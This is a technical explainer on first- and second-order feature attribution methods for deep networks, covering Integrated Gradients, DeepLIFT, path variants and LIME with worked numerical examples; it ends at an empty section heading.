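# Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Hessians: First-Order and Second-Order Feature Attribution for Deep Networks

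## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the parts of the input. Each part, or feature, gets a positive number if it pushed the model's output up and a negative number if it pushed the output down. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table of patient records. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. The explanation for one patient lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use this list to judge whether the prediction is based on sensible evidence.

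People want such lists because a deep neural network is otherwise hard to interpret. Its output comes from a very large number of learned weights, few of which mean anything alone. Different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives of the output along a path between two inputs, LIME fits a simple linear model around the input, and SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which features can be added. These three methods score each feature separately. Integrated Hessians and the Shapley interaction indices also score pairs of features, because the joint effect of two features can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

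### The model, the input and the reference input

Let f be the model, x = (x₁, x₂, …) an input, and f(x) the output, a single number. A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, so to compute an attribution we first pick one class, treat its score as f, and keep that choice fixed. When *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which benchmarks a new attribution method on tabular data, computes Integrated Gradients, it uses the class the model predicts for x at every input along the path, even where the model might predict a different class.

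Saying that fever raised a patient's score means comparing that score with the one the patient would have had without the fever. Attribution methods therefore compare x, explicitly or implicitly, with a second input, called the reference input x'. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector of contributions to the prediction at x, relative to x'. They include the reference because people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. They recommend an input for which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for an object classifier or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word inside the network. Other references suit other problems. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, describe a hospital patient whose predicted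 risk of Alzheimer's disease is higher than a standard patient's, which makes the standard patient the obvious reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list the population average and samples from the training data as common choices.

The attribution for a linear model is hardly disputed. If f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, feature i contributes βᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), its coefficient times the difference between its value and its reference value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a model, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, that predicts the capital from two investments after ten years. If a saver puts 1,000 dollars into the first investment and 10 dollars into the second, then relative to investing nothing, the first contributes 1,050 dollars and the second 100.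 Relative to a reference input of 900 and 10 dollars, the first contributes 105 dollars and the second nothing. Both attributions are correct for the same model and prediction, because they compare the input with different references.

The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes very slightly. For the saver, the gradient is (1.05, 10), whatever the sums invested. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at these numbers, but explaining the present total also requires the sums invested. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature gives 1,050 and 100 again. This product, gradient times input, is the simplest attribution method for a deep network. Ancona and colleagues trace it to 2016 work by Shrikumar and others, who wanted sharper attribution maps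 for images. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a reasonable starting point, since practitioners already inspect the products of coefficient and feature value when they debug linear models.

### Completeness

The saver's 1,050 and 100 dollars add up to 1,150, which is the whole difference between the prediction and the prediction for no investment. An attribution is complete if this always holds. Writing φᵢ for the score of feature i:

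φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(x')

If the model's output at the reference input is close to zero, a complete attribution divides up the prediction itself. This property is called "completeness" in the work on Integrated Gradients, "efficiency" in game theory, and "summation to delta" in DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the layers of a network. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls it "local accuracy" and moves the reference term to the other side of the equation, so that f(x) must equal the sum of all the scores plus a constant φ₀, the output with no features present.

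Completeness matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. If a customer's scores add up to 80 dollars but the premium is 200 dollars above the reference, the scores leave 120 dollars unexplained. Exact sums matter less to a user who only wants to know which of a hundred labels ranked highest.

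Completeness is a weak constraint, though, because it gives only one equation, with as many unknowns as there are features. An attribution that assigned the whole difference to a randomly chosen feature would be complete. In a linear model, the coefficients determine how to divide the difference among the features, but deep networks are not linear. Butler and colleagues use 3x₁x₂ as the prototypical example of the difficulty. Increasing x₁ by one adds nothing to the output when x₂ is 0, but adds 30 when x₂ is 10. Since x₁ has no fixed effect independent of x₂, attribution methods must use something else, and they differ in what they use.

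### Local and post hoc

The literature describes these methods as local and post hoc. "Local" means that an attribution concerns one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature can matter a great deal across a dataset but not at all for a particular patient, or the other way round. Ancona and colleagues use "local" more narrowly, for methods that describe how the output responds to infinitesimally small changes around x. They call a method global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a reference input, so they count Integrated Gradients as global even though it explains a single prediction. This report uses the wider sense of "local", which is more common.

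"Post hoc" means that the analysis comes after training and does not change the model. This distinguishes attribution from building models simple enough to read directly, such as short lists of rules.

An attribution describes the model, even if the model is flawed. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. If a model had learned to exploit this, a good attribution would rank the ID number near the top, even though it has no medical meaning. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it looks to people. Even a faithful attribution is not a causal claim about the world. A high score for cough would not show that treating the cough makes the patient better, and Sarpong and Commey regard confusing faithfulness with causation as a major source of misreading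 in high-stakes uses.

### Origins

Some of the mathematics behind these methods is much older than deep networks. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to estimate in advance what a player can expect from a game with several participants. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, counts it among the central concepts of cooperative game theory, the branch that deals with coalitions. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, began to extend it to games with infinitely many players, none individually significant. The Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing the cost of a project takes its name from their 1974 book. LIME was published in 2016. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues published Integrated Gradients, which they identify with the Aumann–Shapley rule, and Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value and several earlier attempts to explain predictions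 with it. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, then applied Integrated Gradients to its own output to score pairs of features, and named the method Integrated Hessians.

Researchers usually compare new methods with this group, probably because its members work on many kinds of trained network, have free, standard code, and have well-known properties. In May 2026, *AGOP-IxG* still compared its method with gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which derives attributions from game theory, included plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME in its comparison.

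### Two ambiguous terms

The field uses "baseline" for both the input x' and a method used for comparison, sometimes on the same page. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for scoring groups of interacting pixels, has an appendix headed "Baselines" that lists rival methods, including Integrated Gradients. The entry for Integrated Gradients also uses "baseline input" for the method's starting point, such as a black image. *Feature salience* (2026) uses the word for both the all-zero input that SHAP requires and an edge-detection filter that serves as a rival explanation. From here on, this report calls x' the "reference input" and an established method used for comparison a "comparison baseline".

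"First-order" has a similar problem. In calculus it refers to first derivatives, and "second-order" refers to second derivatives, which form a table called the Hessian. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) follows this usage. Its method CAFO, short for context-aware first order, approximates the model's loss with the gradient alone, and a second method, CASO, adds the Hessian. Both look for the small change to an image that would most increase the approximated loss, with a penalty on the number of altered pixels, and score each pixel by how much it changes. The Hessian improves the approximation, but CASO doesn't score pairs of pixels. Adding the Hessian often makes little difference to the pixel scores either. The paper proves that, without the penalty, the two methods give nearly the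 same scores when there are many classes and the model is almost certain of its prediction.

In the other usage, order means the number of features that share a score. Butler and colleagues call the scores of single features first-order and those of pairs second-order, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) speaks of first-order attributions even for Shapley values, which involve no derivatives. This report follows the same usage. A first-order method gives each feature one score, and a second-order method also scores pairs of features, however it computes those scores.

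| Method | Derivatives it uses | What receives a score | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | none | single features | first |
| SHAP, basic form | none | single features | first |
| Integrated Gradients | first | single features | first |
| CASO | first and second | single features | first |
| Shapley interaction indices | none | pairs or larger groups | second or higher |
| Integrated Hessians | first and second | single features and pairs | second |

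### The symptom example

The methods can give different attributions even when a model has only two features. Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score based on fever and cough to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The score is 0 for a patient with neither symptom, 5 for a patient with only one, and 2 for a patient with both. The participants had to divide the 2 between the symptoms.

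In the notation of game theory, v(S) is the output of the model when only the features in the set S are present, and v is the value function. Here

v(none) = 0, v(fever) = 5, v(cough) = 5, v(both) = 2.

The score of 2 has to be divided between the fever and the cough. Adding either symptom to a healthy patient raises the score by 5, so crediting each symptom with that increase gives a total of 10, far more than there is to divide. If we instead start from the patient who has both symptoms, removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. This suggests that each symptom had been contributing −3, for a total of −6.

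Gradient methods cannot work with these four numbers directly, because a symptom that is either present or absent has no rate of change. So let a stand for the amount of fever and b for the amount of cough, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and put

f(a, b) = 5a + 5b − 8ab.

The input is x = (1, 1) and the reference input is x' = (0, 0). The function reproduces all four scores: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 5, and f(1, 1) = 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. If a patient has fever with probability a and, independently, cough with probability b, then f(a, b) is the expected score. Game theorists call f the multilinear extension of these scores. It is the only function that passes through all four values and is a straight line in each variable when the other is fixed.

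The partial derivatives are 5 − 8b for fever and 5 − 8a for cough, and both equal −3 at (1, 1). Both features have the value 1, so gradient times input gives each symptom a score of −3. The scores add up to −6, which has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size, since completeness requires a total of f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 2.

The slope of −3 is accurate. If the fever eases from 1 to 0.9 while the cough stays at 1, the score rises from 2 to 2.3. But the slope depends on how we define f between the corners. Adding 3a(1 − a) to f changes none of the four original scores, but it lowers the derivative for fever at (1, 1) from −3 to −6.

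Some benchmarks would not detect the wrong sign. *AGOP-IxG* takes the absolute value of every score and rescales them to sum to 1, so −3 and −3 become one half each, as would 5 and 5. Gradient times input gets the sign wrong because it uses only the slope at the input. In the direction of fever, that slope is −3, while the slope at the reference input is 5.

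## Integrated Gradients: adding up derivatives along a path

The slope at the input can also miss a feature's effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common building block of deep networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2. The output is 1 higher at the actual input than at the reference, and only x can account for the difference. But f is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, and gradient times input gives x a score of 0. Classifiers often behave like this, because once the predicted probability of a class is close to 1, further evidence barely changes it.

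Gradient times input has the opposite problem just past a threshold, where it overstates the input's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on DeepLIFT, gives an example in which the output stays at 0 until x passes 10 and then rises with slope 1. If x exceeds 10 by a small ε, the output is only ε, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10 + ε.

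Integrated Gradients avoids both errors by averaging the slope along the path from the reference input to the input. In the first example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

### The formula and why it is complete

The method moves from x' to x in a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, it has reached the point x' + t(x − x'). The score of feature i is

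IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + t(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dt

The first factor is the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. The integral is the average, over the line, of the derivative with respect to that feature. All the features change together along the line, so the derivative for one feature is taken when the others are the same fraction of the way from their reference values to their actual values. In a linear model the derivative is the constant βᵢ, and the formula gives βᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). A feature with the same value in both inputs always gets an attribution of 0, so the choice of reference input is important.

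To prove completeness, let g(t) = f(x' + t(x − x')) be the output along the line. As t increases, each feature changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so by the chain rule

g'(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f(x' + t(x − x'))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x'), as completeness requires.

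The proof requires the derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues only require them to exist almost everywhere in the input space, which is true of ordinary networks but isn't enough. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the counterexample max(x₁, x₂), which has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂, and so has none anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software would still return scores. If a programmer writes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, although the two features play the same role.

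In the symptom example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (t, t). The derivative for fever is 5 − 8b, which equals 5 − 8t on this line. It starts at 5, passes through 0 at t = 5/8 and ends at −3. Its average is 5 − 4 = 1, and the same calculation gives 1 for cough. Each symptom therefore gets a score of 1, and the two scores add up to the patient's score of 2.

Adding 3a(1 − a) to f, which doubled the gradient for fever at the input, doesn't change the Integrated Gradients scores, because the extra slope of 3 − 6t averages to 0 along the path. The term 6ab(1 − a) is also 0 at all four corners, but adding it changes the scores to 0 for fever and 2 for cough. Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the model's output for half-present symptoms, even if every real patient either has a symptom or doesn't.

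### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues present the method as satisfying two requirements. The first is sensitivity, which means that if the input and the reference input differ in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients violate this in the ReLU example. Completeness guarantees it, since a single differing feature must account for the whole difference in predictions. A related requirement, which they call Sensitivity(b) and others call "dummy", is that a feature must get a score of 0 if the function does not depend on it.

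Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also violate sensitivity. They send a signal from the output back to the input, and block it at any ReLU where the signal is negative. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is above 1, increasing x₂ from 0 lowers the output, to a minimum of 0. But the signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is negative, so both methods give x₂ a score of 0.

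The second requirement is implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. Training can produce different weights that define the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues think the explanation should not depend on which weights it produces. Integrated Gradients satisfies this requirement because gradients depend only on the function.

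DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both work backwards from the output, one layer at a time. LRP passes back shares of the output, called relevances, while DeepLIFT computes multipliers and chains them together, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the multiplier for a ReLU is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference input. Ancona and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinear unit replaced by its average slope. These "discrete gradients" measure the change across flat regions, so they solve the sensitivity problem.

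They do not obey the chain rule in general, though. In a chain of units with one input each, the discrete slopes do multiply correctly, because the intermediate changes cancel. (The inequality that Sundararajan and colleagues print to show the failure is actually an equality in this case.) The problem appears when several inputs meet in one unit. The paper's appendix compares the network f above with

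g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks are equivalent because their inner sums differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are 0. With (3, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the reference input, the output rises from 0 to 1.

In f, the input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1. The Rescale rule therefore gives x₁ a score of 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5. In g, the input of the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The input of the inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The scores are 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Both attributions are complete, but they differ even though f and g are the same function.

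Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Along the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), each network's output is flat for the first half and then rises, with derivatives of 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and then multiplies the averages, which generally gives a different result from averaging the product. In g, it gives the outer ReLU a slope of 1 because it uses only the two endpoints, although that unit is off for the first half of the path.

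Implementation invariance also has a drawback for researchers who want to know how a network computes its function, because an attribution that depends only on the function cannot show this. DeepLIFT requires less computation than Integrated Gradients, since it needs only one backward pass rather than one for each point on the line.

### Numerical error

The integral rarely has a closed form for a deep network, so software approximates it by averaging the derivative at a finite number of points. The choice of points can change the result considerably, as in the symptom example, where the derivative is 5 − 8t. With four steps, the left endpoints (t = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) give 5, 3, 1 and −1, which average to 2. The right endpoints give 3, 1, −1 and −3, which average to 0. The midpoints give 4, 2, 0 and −2, which average to the correct value, 1.

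We can detect the error using completeness, without knowing the true integral. The two scores should add up to 2, but they add up to 4 with left endpoints and to 0 with right endpoints. The difference, called the completeness gap, is 2 in both cases, as large as the quantity we want to explain. The formula in the 2017 paper uses right endpoints. With m steps it gives each symptom 1 − 4/m, so reducing the gap to 5% of the correct total takes 80 steps.

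Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off by more than that. Later measurements suggest that the lower end of this range is too low for large image classifiers. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap between the sum and the correct total for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. They also tested two variants that follow other paths, which the last part of this section describes.

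| Average completeness gap | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 71% | 37% | 17% | 7% |
| Straight line, chosen points | 40% | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| Blurred path | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
| Guided path | 79% | 79% | 73% | 61% |

The second row comes from Swain and Singhi's own method, which concentrates the points where the gradient changes fastest. For this classifier, that is about a tenth of the way along the path from the black image, where the picture becomes bright enough to recognise. The method chooses the points once, using 200 images, and reuses them for all the others. It helps most with few steps and hardly at all with 128.

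The number of steps needed varies greatly between models. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) integrates from a black image to score routes through a network. On a small image task, the gap was below 1% with eight steps. Language models seem to need more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The scores settled after around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it.

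A small gap does not prove that the individual scores are accurate, because errors with opposite signs cancel in the sum. For the function a² − b², using four right endpoints gives scores of 1.25 and −1.25 at (1, 1). The correct scores are 1 and −1, so each estimate is off by 0.25, but the completeness gap is 0. Swain and Singhi note that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error.

Better integration rules can remove the error for some functions. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, with m well-chosen points, is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. With one point it is the midpoint rule, so a single gradient at t = 0.5 is enough for 5 − 8t. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed a network for graph data, such as molecules, to make use of this. It replaces ReLU with a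 quadratic function, so the output is a polynomial in the inputs. If the network has L such blocks, the derivative along the line has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1, and 2ᴸ⁻¹ points give the exact integral, so three blocks need four points. The guarantee doesn't cover existing ReLU networks unless their ReLUs are replaced and the networks retrained.

### What the 2017 paper showed

Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to five networks. The first was GoogLeNet, an object classifier trained on ImageNet, with a black image as the reference input. In the examples they print, high Integrated Gradients scores match the distinctive parts of the object better than high gradient-times-input scores do. The second network grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that appear to be lesions, and were negative inside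 each spot and positive around its edge. The researchers inferred that the network relies on the boundaries of lesions.

Two networks processed text. One predicted what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. The attributions mostly agreed with rules people had written by hand, such as that "how many" calls for a number, and suggested new ones, such as "total number". They also showed that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The other network translated English into German. In one sentence, most of the credit for "und" went to "and", and most of the credit for "morgen" went to "morning". This network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it is highly nonlinear.

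The last application was to chemistry networks, which predict whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs. As a result, atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond always contributed equally.

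The chemistry case is the strongest evidence of the five because the attributions led to a fault that someone could confirm by inspecting the network. The other cases rely mainly on whether the scores look sensible, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. The paper does not compare the method quantitatively with others. Its authors argued from axioms because they had concluded that the tests they could think of could not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of altering the data.

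### Other paths

The straight line is only one way to get from x' to x. A path is a function γ(t) with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x, and a path method gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂γᵢ × γᵢ'(t) dt

where γᵢ'(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. The completeness proof works for every such path, but the individual scores can differ. Suppose the fever in the symptom example rises from 0 to 1 before the cough begins. Fever then gets 5 and cough −3, and the reverse order swaps the scores. The straight line treats the symptoms equally, and the 2017 paper claims that it is the only path that always does so for interchangeable features, a claim that later work has disputed.

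Sarpong and Commey still describe Integrated Gradients as the most widely used path method. Most alternatives try to remove noise, which here means high scores scattered over parts of an image unrelated to the predicted class. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) trace some of this noise to the straight line itself. In one of their examples, the output hardly changes after the first 30% of the path, but the gradient remains large. It points mostly in directions the path doesn't follow, so individual pixels keep accumulating contributions that largely cancel when summed across the image.

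Guided Integrated Gradients therefore adapts the path to the model. At each step it changes only the pixels with the smallest derivatives, typically the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their final values. It leaves pixels with large derivatives until later, when their derivatives may be smaller. Because each step depends on the last, the steps for one image cannot run in parallel. The path can also stray far from the straight line, so a variant forces it back to the line at fixed points called anchors.

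Kapishnikov and colleagues tested how well attribution scores separate pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an Inception network on ImageNet, the straight line reached 0.655 and the guided path 0.712. On retina images, the straight line reached 0.833 and the guided path only 0.619, but the guided path reached 0.863 with 20 anchors. The guided path's attribution scores may also be far from the integrals they are meant to approximate. Swain and Singhi found that its completeness gap was still 61% at 128 steps, perhaps because the path changes with the number of steps.

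Blur Integrated Gradients, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020), addresses a different concern, that the images along a path may contain shapes absent from the original, especially if the path starts from random noise. Its path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so no separate reference input is needed. Blurring destroys edges and textures without creating new ones. The path also shows at what level of detail the network recognises something. The scores for a steel arch bridge built up while the image was still quite blurred, while those for a Maltese dog built up only once the image was nearly sharp.

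Two more recent methods choose the path by other criteria. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) looks for a path that avoids steep regions of the model. On 100 photographs, hiding the pixels with the highest scores lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the straight line, but the computation took about 14 minutes per image instead of one second. Salek and Enguehard also claim to prove that such a path prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, so that the absolute scores add up to the absolute change in output. This is false for f = a − b. The output is the same at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but every path between them gives scores of 1 and −1, which reflect two real effects that offset each other.

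*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the two images into components. Its path introduces the largest components first, so the broad structure of the picture usually appears before fine texture and noise. Computing attributions along this path takes about 16% longer than along the straight line. To compare paths, the paper adds pixels in order of their scores, then removes them in the same order, and subtracts the model's average confidence during removal from its average confidence during addition. For a ResNet18 classifier on ImageNet, the straight line scored 0.159, the guided path 0.251, the blurred path 0.312 and the spectral path 0.342. The paths ranked the same for two other classifiers. In a pilot study on text, however, the spectral path did about as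 well as the straight line only when its settings made the two nearly identical.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared the guided path with the straight line on six newer image classifiers by removing the highest-scored pixels. The guided path did worse on all six. For ResNet101, the average remaining confidence was 0.577 with the guided path and 0.388 with the straight line, where lower is better. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite on this test for all three of their ImageNet classifiers. Both groups used 200 steps and a black reference image, but they tested different networks and may have removed pixels differently. The advantage of the guided path evidently depends on the setup.

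Myana and colleagues keep the straight line but divide each step's credit differently. They build on *IDGI* (2023), which holds that part of the gradient at each step has no effect on the output and only adds noise. Their method splits the change in output over each step among the features, giving larger shares to those with larger squared derivatives. It beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on the removal test for all six classifiers, and its scores changed far less when the image changed slightly. But the shares are never exactly 0, so a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit, which violates Sensitivity(b).

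*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) also uses the straight line, but averages the attributions for many reference inputs along it. This is equivalent to giving more weight to derivatives near the input, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness. If the reference inputs are spread evenly along the line, the scores add up to less than the full difference, and the shortfall is the average output on the line minus the output at x'. In the symptom example, the full difference is 2 and the shortfall is 7/3, so the scores add up to −1/3 and each symptom gets −1/6.

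## LIME: fitting a local linear model

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only a model's outputs, while path methods also need its derivatives. This makes LIME usable on a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees and has no useful derivatives because its output changes in jumps. It also helps when a company sells access to a model but may return only its predictions. LIME alters the input many times, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model is a surrogate model, meaning a simple model that imitates a complex one, and it imitates the original model only near the input being explained. Its coefficients are the attribution.

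### The algorithm

The first step is to choose features that a person can understand, even if the model uses others. For text, each distinct word is a feature. For an image, the features are "superpixels", which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. For a table, the software by default divides each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and the feature is whether a value falls in the same bin as the original input's value. A list z of 0s and 1s records which features are present, so the original input is a list of 1s. The choice of features limits what LIME can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

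LIME then removes features at random. In the 2016 paper, it randomly chooses how many features to keep, then which ones. The image software instead removes each segment independently with probability 1/2 and fills it with its average colour. By default, it generates 1,000 altered images (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*).

Next, the model makes a prediction for every altered input. This step usually takes the most time. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds, but explaining a prediction of the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

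LIME gives each sample a weight that depends on its distance D from the original input:

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

This function is the exponential kernel, and σ is the kernel width. The original input has weight 1, a sample at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a sample at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

To keep the explanation short, LIME selects K features with Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. When the penalty is large enough, every coefficient is 0. As the penalty decreases, features enter the model one at a time, and LIME takes the first K. It then refits the model on those K features by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

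These last two steps approximately solve a single problem. Writing f(z) for the model's output on the altered input, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the samples. The term Ω(g) measures how complex g is, and here it is 0 if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. An exact solution would require searching through the possible sets of K features, so LIME approximates it by selecting features with Lasso. The general formula also allows other simple surrogates, such as small decision trees. The default image software skips feature selection and uses ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients and keeps all the segments.

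### The symptom example

With two symptoms, there are only four possible inputs, so we can query the model on all of them instead of sampling. Suppose each removed symptom multiplies a sample's weight by a. The patient with both symptoms has weight 1, the patients with one symptom each have weight a, and the patient with neither has weight a². The exponential kernel has this form if D² is the number of removed features, with a = exp(−1/σ²).

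The four weights add up to (1 + a)². Dividing by this total turns them into probabilities, the same ones that result from keeping each symptom independently with probability p = 1/(1 + a). Because the symptoms are independent under these weights, the least-squares coefficient for fever is the average score with fever minus the average score without it. With fever, the average is 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p. Without fever it is 5p. The coefficient for fever is therefore

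5 − 8p

and the coefficient for cough is the same. This is also the slope of the symptom function at the point (p, p). Integrated Gradients averages that slope over the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), while LIME's score is the slope at one point, which depends on the kernel width.

| a | p | Score of each symptom | Sum of the scores | Intercept | Fitted value for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
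| 1 (equal weights) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | −1.4 | −2.8 | 5.12 | 2.32 |
| close to 0 (very narrow kernel) | 1 | −3 | −6 | 8 | 2 |

Equal weights give the same scores as Integrated Gradients, and a very narrow kernel gives the same scores as gradient times input. The sign flips at a = 0.6, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.4.

The software's defaults fall on both sides of this point. For tables, *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) gives a default width of 0.75√m for m features, in a kernel that divides by 2σ² instead of σ². If D² is again the number of removed symptoms, a is 0.64 and each symptom scores 0.13. The image software uses a width of 0.25 and cosine distance, which here equals 1 minus the square root of the fraction of segments kept. Its weights would give each symptom a score of −2.99.

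With equal weights, the scores are complete, but the surrogate gets the prediction wrong for the patient with both symptoms. Its intercept, the fitted score for a patient with no symptoms, is 2 instead of 0, so it predicts 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, while the model's output is 2. The full explanation, including the intercept, therefore fails local accuracy, Lundberg and Lee's version of completeness. With a very narrow kernel, the surrogate's prediction for this patient is correct, but the scores add up to −6 instead of 2.

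Even with equal weights, the scores have the correct sum only for models with two features. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if a set of pixels is bright and 0 otherwise. If these pixels are spread over q segments and LIME replaces removed segments with black, each of the q segments scores about 1/2^(q−1). Two segments get 1/2 each, for a total of 1, but three get 1/4 each, for a total of only 3/4. SHAP keeps the regression but chooses the weights so that completeness always holds.

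### The 2016 experiments

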